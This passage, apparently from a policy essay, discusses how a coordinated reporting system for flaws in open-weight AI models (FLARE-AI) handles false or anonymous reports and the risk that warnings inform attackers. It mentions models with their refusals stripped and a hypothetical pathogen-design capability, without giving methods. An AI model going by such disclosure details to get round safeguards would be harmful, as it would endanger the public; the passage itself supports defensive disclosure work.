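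False reports are more dangerous when one submission can reach dozens of organisations. A competitor could invent a flaw, or a researcher could make a mistake, and cautious hosts might remove a harmless model before anyone checked the claim. If Stability AI had sent every host its 2022 complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5, some would probably have removed the model before the company withdrew the complaint. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, which protects employees who report their own company but makes false reports harder to trace. An anonymous report should go to the coordinating body first, and to the hosts only after somebody has reproduced the result.

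The most serious objection to warning every host is that the warning also tells attackers about the flaw. With ordinary software, a coordinating body can keep a report private until a fix is ready, and the danger falls as people install the fix. Old copies of an open-weight model keep working, so a warning about a dangerous capability will still be useful to an attacker years later. The body could send the details only to hosts it trusts and publish a short notice for everyone else. But details sent to every host would be hard to keep secret, and some of those hosts might be companies that sell models without refusals.

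How much a warning to every host would help attackers depends on the finding. Thousands of refusal-stripped models are already public, so attackers would learn very little from another report that a model's refusals can be removed. If researchers find that an old model can help design a pathogen, and nobody else has noticed, it may be safer to tell only a government and the few largest hosts, who could remove the model without announcing the reason. Most makers of derivatives would then hear nothing, and some would unknowingly go on distributing models with the dangerous capability.
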